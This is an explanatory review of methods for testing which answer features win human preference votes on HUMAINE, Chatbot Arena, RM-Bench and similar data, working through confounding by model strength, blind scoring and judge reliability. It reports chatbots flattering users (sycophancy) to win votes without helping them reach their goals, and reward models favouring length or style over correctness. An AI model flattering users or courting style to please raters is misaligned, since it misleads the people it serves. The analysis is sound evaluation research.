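The method also depends on the preferences of the language model used as the judge, which don't always match people's. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences only about 30% of the time on Reddit questions about law and academic life, which is worse than chance, and about 70% of the time on a mix of general datasets.

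*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) asks a language model to write each feature as a short program, such as a rule that returns "true" if an answer has more than 300 words. The language model doesn't see which answers won. *UNMASK* runs every rule on the data, tests it on one part, and keeps it only if the result holds on the other part. It applies this method separately to each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers.

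| Subset | Rule | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.11 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen answers | 161 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen answers | 2.83 |

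In another subset, Precise_IF, none of 95 candidate rules was significant. These odds ratios compare answers that satisfy a rule with answers that don't, whereas Prolific's are per standard deviation, so the two aren't comparable. A feature with a large odds ratio may still be relevant. Refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, so the odds ratio of 161 may simply reflect good answers. The results for Focus are more troubling for users of the benchmark, because a reward model could do well there just by giving long answers lower scores.

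Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these features. This matters because a model can learn a feature that isn't causal, but it doesn't learn every correlation in its data. In their work on another task, sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other were more likely to be labelled "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 10. Neither of the two classifiers they trained on the data relied on this pattern.

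Anyone can rerun a rule, such as a count of exclamation marks, and get the same result. But rules can't capture features that depend on meaning, such as whether praise is deserved or just flattery.

### Blind re-scoring and the 66% ceiling

Prolific looked for features in its HUMAINE data by showing a language model conversations and participants' choices and asking it to explain the choices. It condensed the explanations into features, such as whether an answer adapted to the user, cited named sources or committed to a recommendation. A scorer who didn't know which side had won then scored these features. With the blind scores, predictions of people's choices became 1.4 percentage points worse. Prolific concluded that the confident explanations had been rationalisations.

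If a scorer knows who won and, when in doubt, rates the winner as more decisive, decisiveness will appear to predict winning even if voters never noticed it. Explanations of reward models' choices have a similar problem. He et al. checked GPT-4o's explanations by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the reward in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the explanations. For an explainer trained on feedback from the reward model, the figure was 38% to 48%.

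The proposed features may still have small effects that the blind test missed. Prediction accuracy shows whether a set of features explains most votes, but a real effect as small as the one Prolific reports for sycophancy would barely raise it. One of the proposed features, adapting to the user, closely resembles "grounding in the user's situation", which Prolific elsewhere reports as a winning feature with a within-model odds ratio of 1.21.

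None of Prolific's other methods predicted choices with much more than 66% accuracy either. Combining measured properties, such as length and hedging, with quality scores from a language model gave 66%. Sentence embeddings gave about 59%. Having a language model read both conversations and pick the winner changed accuracy by only about a percentage point, even when the model also saw the participant's past reasoning. Most of the difficulty comes from close contests, where the two conversations look alike on everything Prolific can score.

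Prolific doesn't claim that the remaining third of votes is noise. People may be responding to something real that nobody has measured, or they may choose differently on different days. Telling these apart would require showing the same people the same comparisons twice, which Prolific hasn't yet done. Prolific suggests that the ceiling is linked to the single factor that explains 65% of the variance in participants' ratings. The similar numbers are weak evidence for this, since random guessing explains 0% of the variance but gets 50% of choices right.

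With so much of the voting unexplained, some of the effects that Prolific attributes to measured features may also belong to unmeasured ones.

### Circular features

A feature is circular if it re-scores what the raters were asked to rate. Such a feature can predict votes well and still explain very little. For example, HUMAINE participants rate communication style, among other things. If a language model scores the same conversations for clarity and the clearer side usually wins, this mainly shows that the language model and the participants judge communication in similar ways. It doesn't show which property of the text made people prefer it.

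HUMAINE is especially prone to this problem because participants' ratings on all the dimensions tend to move together, so a feature that re-scores one dimension also partly re-scores the overall vote. Prolific therefore bases its argument on features that don't repeat the rated dimensions. Sycophancy qualifies, since nobody asked participants which model flattered them more. Engagement is more doubtful. Prolific treats it as non-circular, but participants did rate "interaction fluidity and adaptiveness", which is similar. Goal achievement also overlaps with the rating for task performance, but the overlap is less of a problem because goal achievement serves as the yardstick in the tests for a distractor.

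Several of the 24 features in Sharma and colleagues' study overlap with helpfulness, which the crowdworkers were already judging. The crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, and GPT-4 judged which answer was more informative and more relevant. This overlap probably accounts for part of the 71.3% accuracy. The result for agreement with the user's beliefs is more useful, because an answer can agree with someone without being helpful.

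A useful check is whether a scorer could rate the feature without forming an opinion about which answer is better. This is possible for length and largely possible for unearned praise, but nearly impossible for "well written".

### A procedure for scoring features

These problems suggest five steps for a researcher who wants to test a list of features:

1. **Fix the definitions first.** Write down what counts as the feature, with borderline examples, before looking at which features win. A definition of sycophancy should specify whether agreeing with a correct claim counts.
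2. **Score blind to the outcome.** Hide the votes and the names of the models from the scorer, and randomise which answer comes first.
3. **Check agreement with human scorers.** Have several people score a sample independently, and compare the language model's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. Raw agreement can mislead when a feature is rare. If 8% of answers flatter, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time.
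4. **Hold out data.** Choose the features on one part of the data and estimate their effects on another. Keep all of one person's votes in the same part, so that a rater's habits can't leak from one to the other.
5. **Correct for the number of features tested.** At the usual 5% threshold, 14 independent features with no real effect have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 95 such features have a 99% chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.36% for 14. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Ravuru and Srivastava use, is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. In either case, the count has to include every feature the researcher tested and then dropped.

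## Separating a feature's effect from the strength of the model that shows it

Even a carefully chosen list of accurately scored features leaves out most of what makes one model better than another, so the first test for a distractor controls for the overall strength of the two models.

### A strong model with a habit

Suppose voters compare two models' answers 1,000 times, and headings don't affect their votes. The stronger model wins 75% of the comparisons. It uses headings in 80% of its answers, and the weaker model uses them in 20%.

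| Who uses headings | Comparisons | Stronger model wins | Answer with headings wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model | 640 | 480 | 480 |
| Only the weaker model | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 160 | 120 | – |
| Neither | 160 | 120 | – |

The stronger model wins 75% of the time whether or not its answer has headings. In the 680 comparisons where only one answer has headings, that answer wins 490, or 72%, because it usually comes from the stronger model. A researcher who pooled these comparisons without accounting for model strength would wrongly conclude that voters prefer headings.

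### The regression with model strength

The remedy is to give each model a strength of its own in the regression:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + β(f_A − f_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the overall strengths of the two models, f_A and f_B are the amounts of the feature in their conversations, and β is the within-model effect. In the example, the stronger model's θ is higher by log 3, or about 1.10, and β is 0. Leaving out θ_A and θ_B gives the pooled effect.

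To see which data determine β, write f_A as the model's average m_A plus e_A, its deviation from that average in this conversation. Then

β(f_A − f_B) = β(m_A − m_B) + β(e_A − e_B)

A model's strength θ and its average m for the feature are the same in all its conversations. If β increases, lowering each model's θ by the same amount times its m leaves the first part of the prediction unchanged, so β can be estimated only from deviations from these averages. When models A and B meet many times, the estimate depends on whether A does better in the meetings where its flattery exceeds its usual level by more than B's does. If a model praised every user equally, its own praise would not help estimate β.

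The regression gives each model a single strength, θ, for all tasks, so a feature's estimated effect, β, can partly reflect a model's skill at particular tasks. Suppose a model is unusually good at commenting on poems, and it also praises poets more than it praises people with tax questions. Its extra wins on poems will count towards β, because θ can't rise for poems alone. HUMAINE participants send both models the same messages, so the topic is the same for both, but one model may still be better at that topic than it is overall.

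### HUMAINE's pooled and within-model effects

Prolific ran both versions of the regression on 49,383 votes. The table adds the logarithms of its odds ratios, which are the regression coefficients.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Pooled coefficient | Within-model coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | 1.49 | 1.28 | 0.399 | 0.247 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 0.285 | 0.113 |
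| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.062 | −0.041 |

Prolific says that about 60% of the pooled sycophancy effect comes from differences between models. This matches the change in the log odds ratio, which falls from 0.285 in the pooled estimate to 0.113 within models, a drop of 0.172, or 60%. Prolific's confidence interval for the within-model odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 1.15, so the drop could be anywhere from 51% to 67% even if the pooled estimate had no error.

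Goal achievement has more than twice the within-model effect of sycophancy. Longer answers do slightly worse in both the pooled and within-model analyses, so length fails the first test for a distractor. Sycophancy passes that test, but its effect looks 2.5 times as large when votes are pooled across models, so Prolific warns against training a reward model on pooled votes.

### A problem with the explanation

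Prolific's explanation for the 60% seems to have the sign wrong. It attributes the figure to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", adding that models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom and that the best models avoid it.

If the habits are swapped, so that the weaker model uses headings 80% of the time and the stronger one 20%, the answer with headings wins only 190 of the 680 comparisons, or 28%. A habit of weak models looks worse in pooled data than it is, so controlling for strength should make its measured effect go up, but the effect of sycophancy went down.

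The standard algebra for an omitted variable gives the same answer. Let x be A's sycophancy advantage in standard deviations and D the strength gap θ_A − θ_B. In a linear regression, leaving out D changes the coefficient on x as follows:

β_pooled = β_within + δ, where δ = Cov(D, x) / Var(x)

The extra term δ is how much stronger a model tends to be than its opponent when its answer is one standard deviation more sycophantic. From HUMAINE's figures, δ is 0.285 − 0.113 = +0.172, so the more sycophantic answer tended to come from the stronger model in the pairs that people compared. If δ had been −0.172, the pooled odds ratio would have been 0.94, and sycophancy would have appeared to lose votes.

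The same subtraction gives +0.152 for goal achievement, which makes sense if better models achieve more goals, and −0.021 for length. Taken at face value, sycophancy is associated with model strength slightly more than goal achievement is. That is hard to reconcile with a ranking in which the sycophantic models are near the bottom.

The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, but the explanation still fails. Because of noncollapsibility, discussed below, adding the strengths would tend to raise the sycophancy coefficient if there were no other effects.

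Matchmaking might account for part of the conflict. Petrova and colleagues describe an algorithm that favours matchups with the most uncertain outcomes, so the pairs people see aren't a random sample of all possible pairs. Weak models that flatter might mostly be paired with one another, while in close matches further up the ranking, the slightly better model might also flatter slightly more. But in that case the better models in those close matches, not the weak ones, would be inflating the pooled effect.

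Close matches also limit how large δ can be, because δ equals the correlation between D and x multiplied by the standard deviation of D. If that standard deviation were 0.5 (a gap of 0.5 makes one model a 62% favourite), a δ of about 0.17 would require a correlation of 0.34. If it were 0.3, the same δ would require a correlation of 0.57.

Some of Prolific's other findings point towards a positive δ. The reasoning models in its preference ranking, which work through a problem before answering, finish in the bottom half, and when they win they tend to be less sycophantic than their opponents. Unpopular models with low sycophancy would help produce the pattern in the odds ratios.

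Prolific also offers a "taste board", which ranks models after removing the contribution of sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence. Its order has a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary ranking. An effect of 0.113 per standard deviation is too small to reorder a ranking much, wherever the sycophantic models are. Prolific instead attributes the similarity to those models already being near the bottom, but one of the larger changes is near the top, where Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to tenth.

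A table of each model's average sycophancy and strength would settle the question. For now, the explanation conflicts with the odds ratios. The within-model odds ratio of 1.12 doesn't depend on the explanation, but the claim that the best models avoid flattery needs separate evidence.

### When the strength term hides a real effect

The word "artefact" may also be too strong for the part of the effect that disappears. If ten equally capable models differ only in how much they flatter, and voters like flattery, the most flattering model will win most often and get the highest θ. If each model also flatters to the same degree in every conversation, a large β with equal strengths fits the votes as well as a β of zero with strengths that happen to follow flattery, so the votes alone can't show which is right.

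Real models vary in how sycophantic they are from one conversation to the next, so researchers can estimate β. But β then measures the reward for flattering more than the model usually does, and a steady habit might have a different effect. For example, taking the user's side for six turns may build trust that a single compliment would not. The regression attributes only β times the model's average sycophancy to the habit and includes any further benefit in θ as "strength". A developer deciding whether to release a more flattering model would want to know about that benefit too.

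Errors in scoring the feature have a similar effect. Suppose that 50% of the variance in measured sycophancy gaps is real variation within models, 20% is real differences between the models' averages, and 30% is scoring noise. The pooled coefficient is then about 70% of the true effect. Controlling for strength removes the differences between averages but leaves all the noise, so the within-model coefficient is only 50/80, or 62.5%, of the true effect. The coefficient falls by about a tenth without any confounding by quality, because θ has absorbed some of the reward for sycophancy.

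### Odds ratios that change without confounding

A feature's pooled odds ratio can differ from its within-model odds ratio even when there is no confounding, because controlling for model strength, like controlling for goal achievement, can itself change the odds ratio. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) calls odds ratios "non-collapsible" for this reason.

Suppose a feature appears at random and doubles a model's odds of winning in every matchup. Without the feature, the model would win 10% of the time against strong opponents and 90% of the time against weak ones, and it faces each kind in half of its matchups. The feature raises these win rates to 18.2% and 94.7%. The average win rate rises from 50% to 56.5%, an odds ratio of only 1.3. Both odds ratios are correct, and neither is confounded, because the feature appears at random. The odds ratio of 2 describes the feature's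 effect in a given matchup, and 1.3 describes its effect across the whole mixture.

*Making apples from oranges*, a paper on comparing such estimates, gives a much more extreme example. A randomised treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10 at every value of another variable, but the odds ratio is only about 1.6 if the analysis leaves that variable out.

In HUMAINE, the effect is probably small. The strength gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding them to the regression would raise an unconfounded coefficient by about 4%. The sycophancy coefficient fell instead, so 60% slightly understates the part due to confounding. The effect could be much larger in a dataset with many lopsided matchups. Pearce notes that a ratio of probabilities doesn't have this problem, so it would help for researchers to report predicted win rates alongside odds ratios.

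### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses the same regression as Prolific, but to estimate each model's strength with style held fixed, rather than a feature's effect with model strength held fixed. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced the method with four features: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

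For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. A 20-token difference therefore counts for far more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. The table gives the fitted coefficients.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
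| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. Length had an odds ratio of about 1.28 per normalised unit, against 0.96 per standard deviation in HUMAINE. A length effect found on one platform may therefore not hold on another. The two studies differed in how they measured length and in their voters, models and kinds of conversation, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

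When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. As with the Reddit summaries, controlling for length may remove some deserved credit. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and better.

Arena, as the site is now called, later added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these win rates are pooled across models, so they mix the appeal of a cheerful tone with the strength of the models that use it. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones,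 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

Arena has since adapted the regression to new sources of bias. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each. In August 2025 it had gone back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

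Arena also gives less weight to matchups that occur often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says this keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. The choice of pairs can still bias a pooled feature effect of the kind Prolific reports, because δ depends on which models are compared. Anyone can try the method on published votes with Arena-Rank, LMArena's open-source ranking code, which accepts extra features.

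Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Slower answers did better even after the controls. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured difference could also explain the result. For example, a model may take longer to produce its better answers, in which case controlling for its overall strength wouldn't separate the effect of the wait from that of answer quality.

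### Pairs from a single model

A researcher can avoid estimating strengths altogether by sampling both answers from the same model. Then θ_A − θ_B is zero, and the regression is just

log-odds that A wins = β(f_A − f_B)

This design controls for everything constant about the model, including unmeasured habits. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built a training set that lacked this control. It used 60,000 prompts, and for each one the preferred answer came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected answer from a weaker model, Mistral-7B. The label therefore recorded only which model had written the answer, so any habit that distinguished Gemma's answers from Mistral's could predict it.

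They used these pairs to train a third model, LLaMA-2-7B, without a separate reward model. It began to use more emojis and bold text, and the training pairs had shown a similar difference in style. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens. The model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

Much of the harm came from the labels. When a reward model chose the winner of each Gemma–Mistral pair, the trained model's win rate was 11.5%, compared with 13.1% for pairs from Gemma alone and 12.1% for pairs from Mistral alone. This comparison still somewhat disadvantages the Gemma–Mistral pairs, because Huang and Goyal picked the best and worst of five answers for the single-model pairs but drew only one answer from each model for the mixed pairs.

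Two answers from the same model can still differ in quality, and unmeasured differences can affect β. Their wording can also differ almost as much as that of answers from different models. Huang and Goyal counted the tokens one would have to change to turn one answer into the other. The average was 526 for two Mistral answers, 542 for a Mistral answer and a Gemma one, and 370 for two Gemma answers. A single model's answers may also contain too little of a feature, or vary too little in it, to test its effect.

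### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the same idea to test reward models in *RM-Bench*. Earlier benchmarks often took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both answers, except for one set of dangerous requests, where its refusal is paired with a harmful answer from a different, uncensored model. For questions of fact, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert errors into a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that was right and one that was wrong.

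GPT-4o then rewrites each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three where the styles match, "easy" accuracy on those where the good answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy on those where the bad answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores answers on their content should do well on all three measures.

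Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, was right in 70.1% of cases overall but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. Another reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a vague closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

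RM-Bench has no human voters, so it measures reward models' preferences but not whether people share them. It also holds style fixed only approximately. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher is at a disadvantage even when the styles are nominally the same. Lengths are closer in maths and code, where the averages for correct and wrong answers are within about 3% of each other in every style.

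## Checking the feature against goal achievement

Sycophancy still wins votes in HUMAINE after controlling for model strength. To call it a distractor, Prolific also has to show that sycophantic answers don't help users achieve their goals more than other answers do. This requires a score for goal achievement, and any conclusion about whether a feature is a distractor depends on how good that score is.

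### From transcript to score

In the original HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues gave the scoring to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. It read one conversation at a time and rated it from 1 to 5 on goal achievement, task complexity, user satisfaction and user engagement. It had to justify each score in writing before giving any numbers, because a model that picks a number first may then invent reasons for it. The rubric for goal achievement had five levels:

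| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The goal failed completely, and the user says so or gives up |
| 2 | The goal mostly failed, and the core need is unmet |
| 3 | The main question has an answer, but the user needs follow-up |
| 4 | The conversation clearly accomplished the stated goal |
| 5 | The model was proactive and went beyond the request |

The researchers told GPT-4.1 to grade strictly and use the whole scale. They say internal testing supported their choice of model, but they don't report how often GPT-4.1 agreed with human scorers.

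For the June 2026 report, a language model scored fourteen features of the conversations, including goal achievement. Prolific doesn't say whether it kept the same rubric or the five-point scale.

### The verdicts

| Feature | Within-model odds ratio | Odds ratio with goal achievement controlled | Correlation with goal achievement | Prolific's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.31 | 1.23 | Not given | Quality |
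| Grounding in the user's situation | 1.21 | 1.17 | Not given | Quality |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 or 1.13 | Unchanged | 0.04 | Distractor |
| Calibration | 0.91 | Not given | Not given | The opposite, ungrounded confidence, is a distractor |
| Length | 0.96 | Not given | −0.02 | Not a distractor |

Sycophancy meets all three conditions. Prolific gives the odds ratio for sycophancy as 1.12 in one place and 1.13 in another, a difference well within the margin of error.

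The conclusion about confidence has weaker evidence. Prolific found that better-calibrated answers do slightly worse, but it doesn't publish how calibration correlates with goal achievement or what effect calibration has after controlling for goal achievement. Votes from Arena give mixed support. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of users' choices to 115,396 comparisons. They controlled for the strength of each language model and the accuracy of each answer, which another language model had scored from 0 to 10. For an average user, an answer with tentative hedging would win 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without it. But "assertive hedging", the other category, also lowered the win rate slightly, to 48.8%, so people may dislike hesitant wording without preferring confident wording.

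Length has already failed the first test. Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winners are the wordier answer. That can't be true of all pairs, because with an odds ratio of 0.96 the longer answer should win about 49% of the time. The 15% presumably counts only winners that were longer by some margin.

Participants praise some models as thorough but also complain about "walls of text" from the same models. Prolific concludes that people reward information, not word count. If so, the correlation of −0.02 may be a balance between detail that helps users and padding that doesn't, and length could still matter for some answers.

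### Why engagement counts as quality

On the log scale, controlling for goal achievement reduces the coefficient for engagement from 0.270 to 0.207, leaving 77% of the effect, and the coefficient for grounding from 0.191 to 0.157, leaving 82%. Because most of each effect remains, only the correlations with goal achievement distinguish these features from sycophancy.

Prolific doesn't publish these correlations, but the algebra that links the tests gives rough estimates of 0.37 for engagement and 0.15 for grounding, based on how far each coefficient fell. Because the published odds ratios are rounded, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5 for engagement and from 0.1 to 0.2 for grounding. Engagement is clearly related to goal achievement. Grounding is borderline and would count as a distractor under a loose definition of "near zero".

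Prolific argues for treating the features differently partly because a grounded answer "answered my question, for my case", which is a good reason to choose it even if a general answer would also have met the stated goal. Flattery is not a good reason, since people reward it whether or not the answer is good. Prolific also distinguishes preference, which is what a crowd picks, from taste, which is the ability to tell that an answer is good and not merely liked. In its view, training on raw preferences produces answers that win side-by-side tests but that anyone with taste would recognise as worse.

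Prolific also argues that voters mostly show good taste. For every vote in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering, it counted 2.49 in which the more effective answer won without being either.

The argument for grounding is convincing, because an answer that fits the user's circumstances is usually more useful. Engagement is harder to assess. In Petrova and colleagues' rubric, it measures how deeply the *user* takes part, from a single question to "deep co-creation". Both models receive the same messages from the user, so this score could hardly differ between them. Prolific must therefore be measuring something about the answers instead, but it says only that engagement is "distinct from agreeableness". A lively, personal tone might raise such a score without making the answer better.

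The ratio of 2.49 to 1 doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on the assumption that a win by flattery is undeserved. Prolific itself calls taste "normative". A developer could reasonably adopt its classification, but that classification rests partly on a value judgement.

### Scores near the top of the scale

GPT-4.1 was told to grade strictly, but it gave 92.6% of conversations in Petrova and colleagues' study a 4 or a 5. The mean was 4.32, which implies that roughly 40% scored 5 and just over half scored 4. Even if the two scores in a pair were unrelated, they would be equal about 44% of the time. Equal scores can't be used to tell which conversation helped more, although participants seldom rated the two conversations as tied overall.

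This bunching pushes correlations towards zero. One possible cause is that the tasks were easy and most users got what they wanted. The scores would then be right, but the correlations might not hold for harder tasks. Suppose flattery has a correlation of −0.20 with goal achievement across tasks of every difficulty, because flattering answers tend to leave out the flaws in a user's plan. On easy tasks, where goal achievement varies only half as much, the same relationship would give a correlation of about −0.10.

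The judge may also be too lenient, in which case the correlations are too small even for the tasks in the study. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared a language-model judge with clinicians on conversations between patients and health AI agents. The judge was stricter than the clinicians on safety, but it scored task completion 0.22 points higher on average, the only one of six dimensions on which it gave higher scores. The judge and clinicians were within a point of each other on 88% of task-completion scores. A similar figure for HUMAINE would mean little, because two scorers choosing between 4 and 5 at random would always be within a point of each other.

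Goal achievement still predicts votes in the June data, so if Prolific kept the old scale, the bunching didn't remove all of its information.

Fradkin and colleagues had a similar problem. In their data, 40% of the answers scored a perfect 10 for accuracy, so they estimated a separate effect for each step on the scale. For an average user, a 10 would beat a 7 in only 57% of comparisons, while a 7 would beat a 3 in 73%. Goal achievement could work the same way. If voters mind outright failures far more than they value a proactive extra, a regression that treats every step as equal will control poorly for the failures.

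### Messages that reach both models

HUMAINE adds another source of error because it sends each user message to both models. Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian meals, and model A includes chicken while model B doesn't. If the user replies, "But I'm vegetarian," B's transcript now contains a complaint about a mistake that B didn't make. If the user then writes "Perfect, thanks" because of B's next answer, A's transcript ends with praise that A may not have earned.

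The rubric makes this a problem because a score of 1 depends on the user saying that the conversation failed or giving up, and a score of 3 depends on the user needing follow-up. GPT-4.1 receives one transcript at a time, so it can't determine which model prompted a reaction. The shared messages will tend to pull the two scores together, and some of the remaining difference will be error. Scoring only the models' answers, or comparing both transcripts side by side, would avoid much of this.

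### Random error in the score

Controlling for a poorly measured variable removes only part of its influence. Two conversations may both score 4 for goal achievement even though one was more helpful. If engaging answers tend to be more helpful, that conversation will also tend to have the higher engagement score, and the regression will attribute some of the effect of helpfulness to engagement.

To see how large this false effect can be, suppose voters care only about goal achievement. Let b be its effect on the log-odds of winning, and let r be its true correlation with some other feature. Let λ be the reliability of the goal-achievement score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences. The feature's correlation with the score is then r√λ, and the score's own effect is b√λ. Putting these into the earlier formula for a controlled effect gives

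false coefficient = b·r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

If the score measures goal achievement perfectly, λ is 1 and the false coefficient is zero. With b = 0.4, r = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, the false coefficient is 0.05, an odds ratio of 1.05. This coefficient is more than four times the standard error implied by Prolific's confidence interval for sycophancy, so a feature that no voter cares about would appear to have a clear independent influence. The value of b used here is HUMAINE's pooled coefficient for goal achievement, and the within-model coefficient is only 0.25.

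A reliability of 0.6 isn't especially pessimistic, because the regression uses the difference between two scores, which is less reliable than the scores themselves. If each score has a reliability of 0.8 and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

For sycophancy, r is 0.04, so the false coefficient is under 0.01. Random error could produce the whole sycophancy effect of 0.113 only if r were about 0.57, and the correlation measured on Prolific would then have been around 0.44. Random error alone therefore doesn't explain the sycophancy result.

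Imperfect control for goal achievement is a bigger concern for engagement and grounding, because they are more closely related to it. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much of each effect would remain if Prolific could control for goal achievement perfectly, assuming that the actual goal achievement score has a reliability of 0.6. The estimates for engagement and grounding use the approximate correlations above.

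| Feature | Odds ratio, no control | Odds ratio, reported control | Odds ratio, perfect control (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Grounding | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

On these assumptions, just over half of the engagement effect would remain on the log scale, rather than four-fifths. This slightly weakens Prolific's claim that engagement adds to quality independently of goal achievement. However, it strengthens the link between engagement and goal achievement, and that link is the better reason for treating engagement as quality.

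### A judge that reacts to flattery

A judge that systematically marks flattering answers up or down is a bigger threat than random error. Suppose it raises the goal-achievement score by 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of flattery. The true correlation between flattery and goal achievement would then be about −0.10 rather than the measured 0.04, and flattery would be harmful even though people prefer it. If the judge instead lowered the score by 0.26, the true correlation would be about 0.30, and the odds ratio for sycophancy, controlling for goal achievement, would fall to about 1.04.

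For the sycophancy effect to disappear, the true correlation would have to be about 0.46, which requires a penalty of around 0.42. A bias that large seems unlikely, and it would be easy to detect. People could score 400 pairs of conversations by hand, which would give the correlation a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to see whether flattery and goal achievement were strongly related.

Smaller biases of this kind do occur. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about software code, the gap between language-model and human scores correlated with answer length at 0.18. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four language models and two clinicians judge whether 50 medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict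 on one. Combining the models' judgments didn't make them more valid, because the models erred in the same direction. A judge with this bias could overrate overconfident answers like the one about the mole, so the bias matters for Prolific's verdict on confidence.

Prolific itself lists "why AI judges need checking against clinicians" among the subjects of its separate project on health advice.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used a platform called MOOVE, on which clinicians choose between two medical answers and also rate both from −2 to +2. In 39.0% of 5,168 comparisons, clinicians rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the rejected one. Nearly all of these were ties, since clinicians rated the chosen answer less accurate in only 2.1% of all comparisons. Like HUMAINE's scores, these human ratings often can't separate the two answers.

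Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different ratings predict the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588. All the features combined reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Some of the overlap is probably a halo effect, because the same clinician chose the answer and rated it. Classifying completeness as a "surface" feature is also doubtful in medicine, where an incomplete answer can be dangerous.

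### Length in other preference data

LMSYS's style-control figures already showed length winning votes on Chatbot Arena. Three later studies also found that longer answers did better.

| Data | How longer answers did | Relation to substance |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | Odds of winning multiplied by 0.96 per standard deviation | Correlation of −0.02 with goal achievement |
| Arena (Fradkin and colleagues) | Won 60% of the time when one standard deviation longer | Judged accuracy held fixed |
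| PRISM (Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*) | Rated 5.56 points higher out of 100 per standard deviation | Raters saw longer answers as more factual and informative |
| MOOVE (Elhassan and colleagues) | Winners were longer than losers | Long answers failed on accuracy 50% of the time, short ones 24% |

PRISM is a public dataset from 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Longer answers were still rated higher than shorter ones from the same model, but by only 1.84 points.

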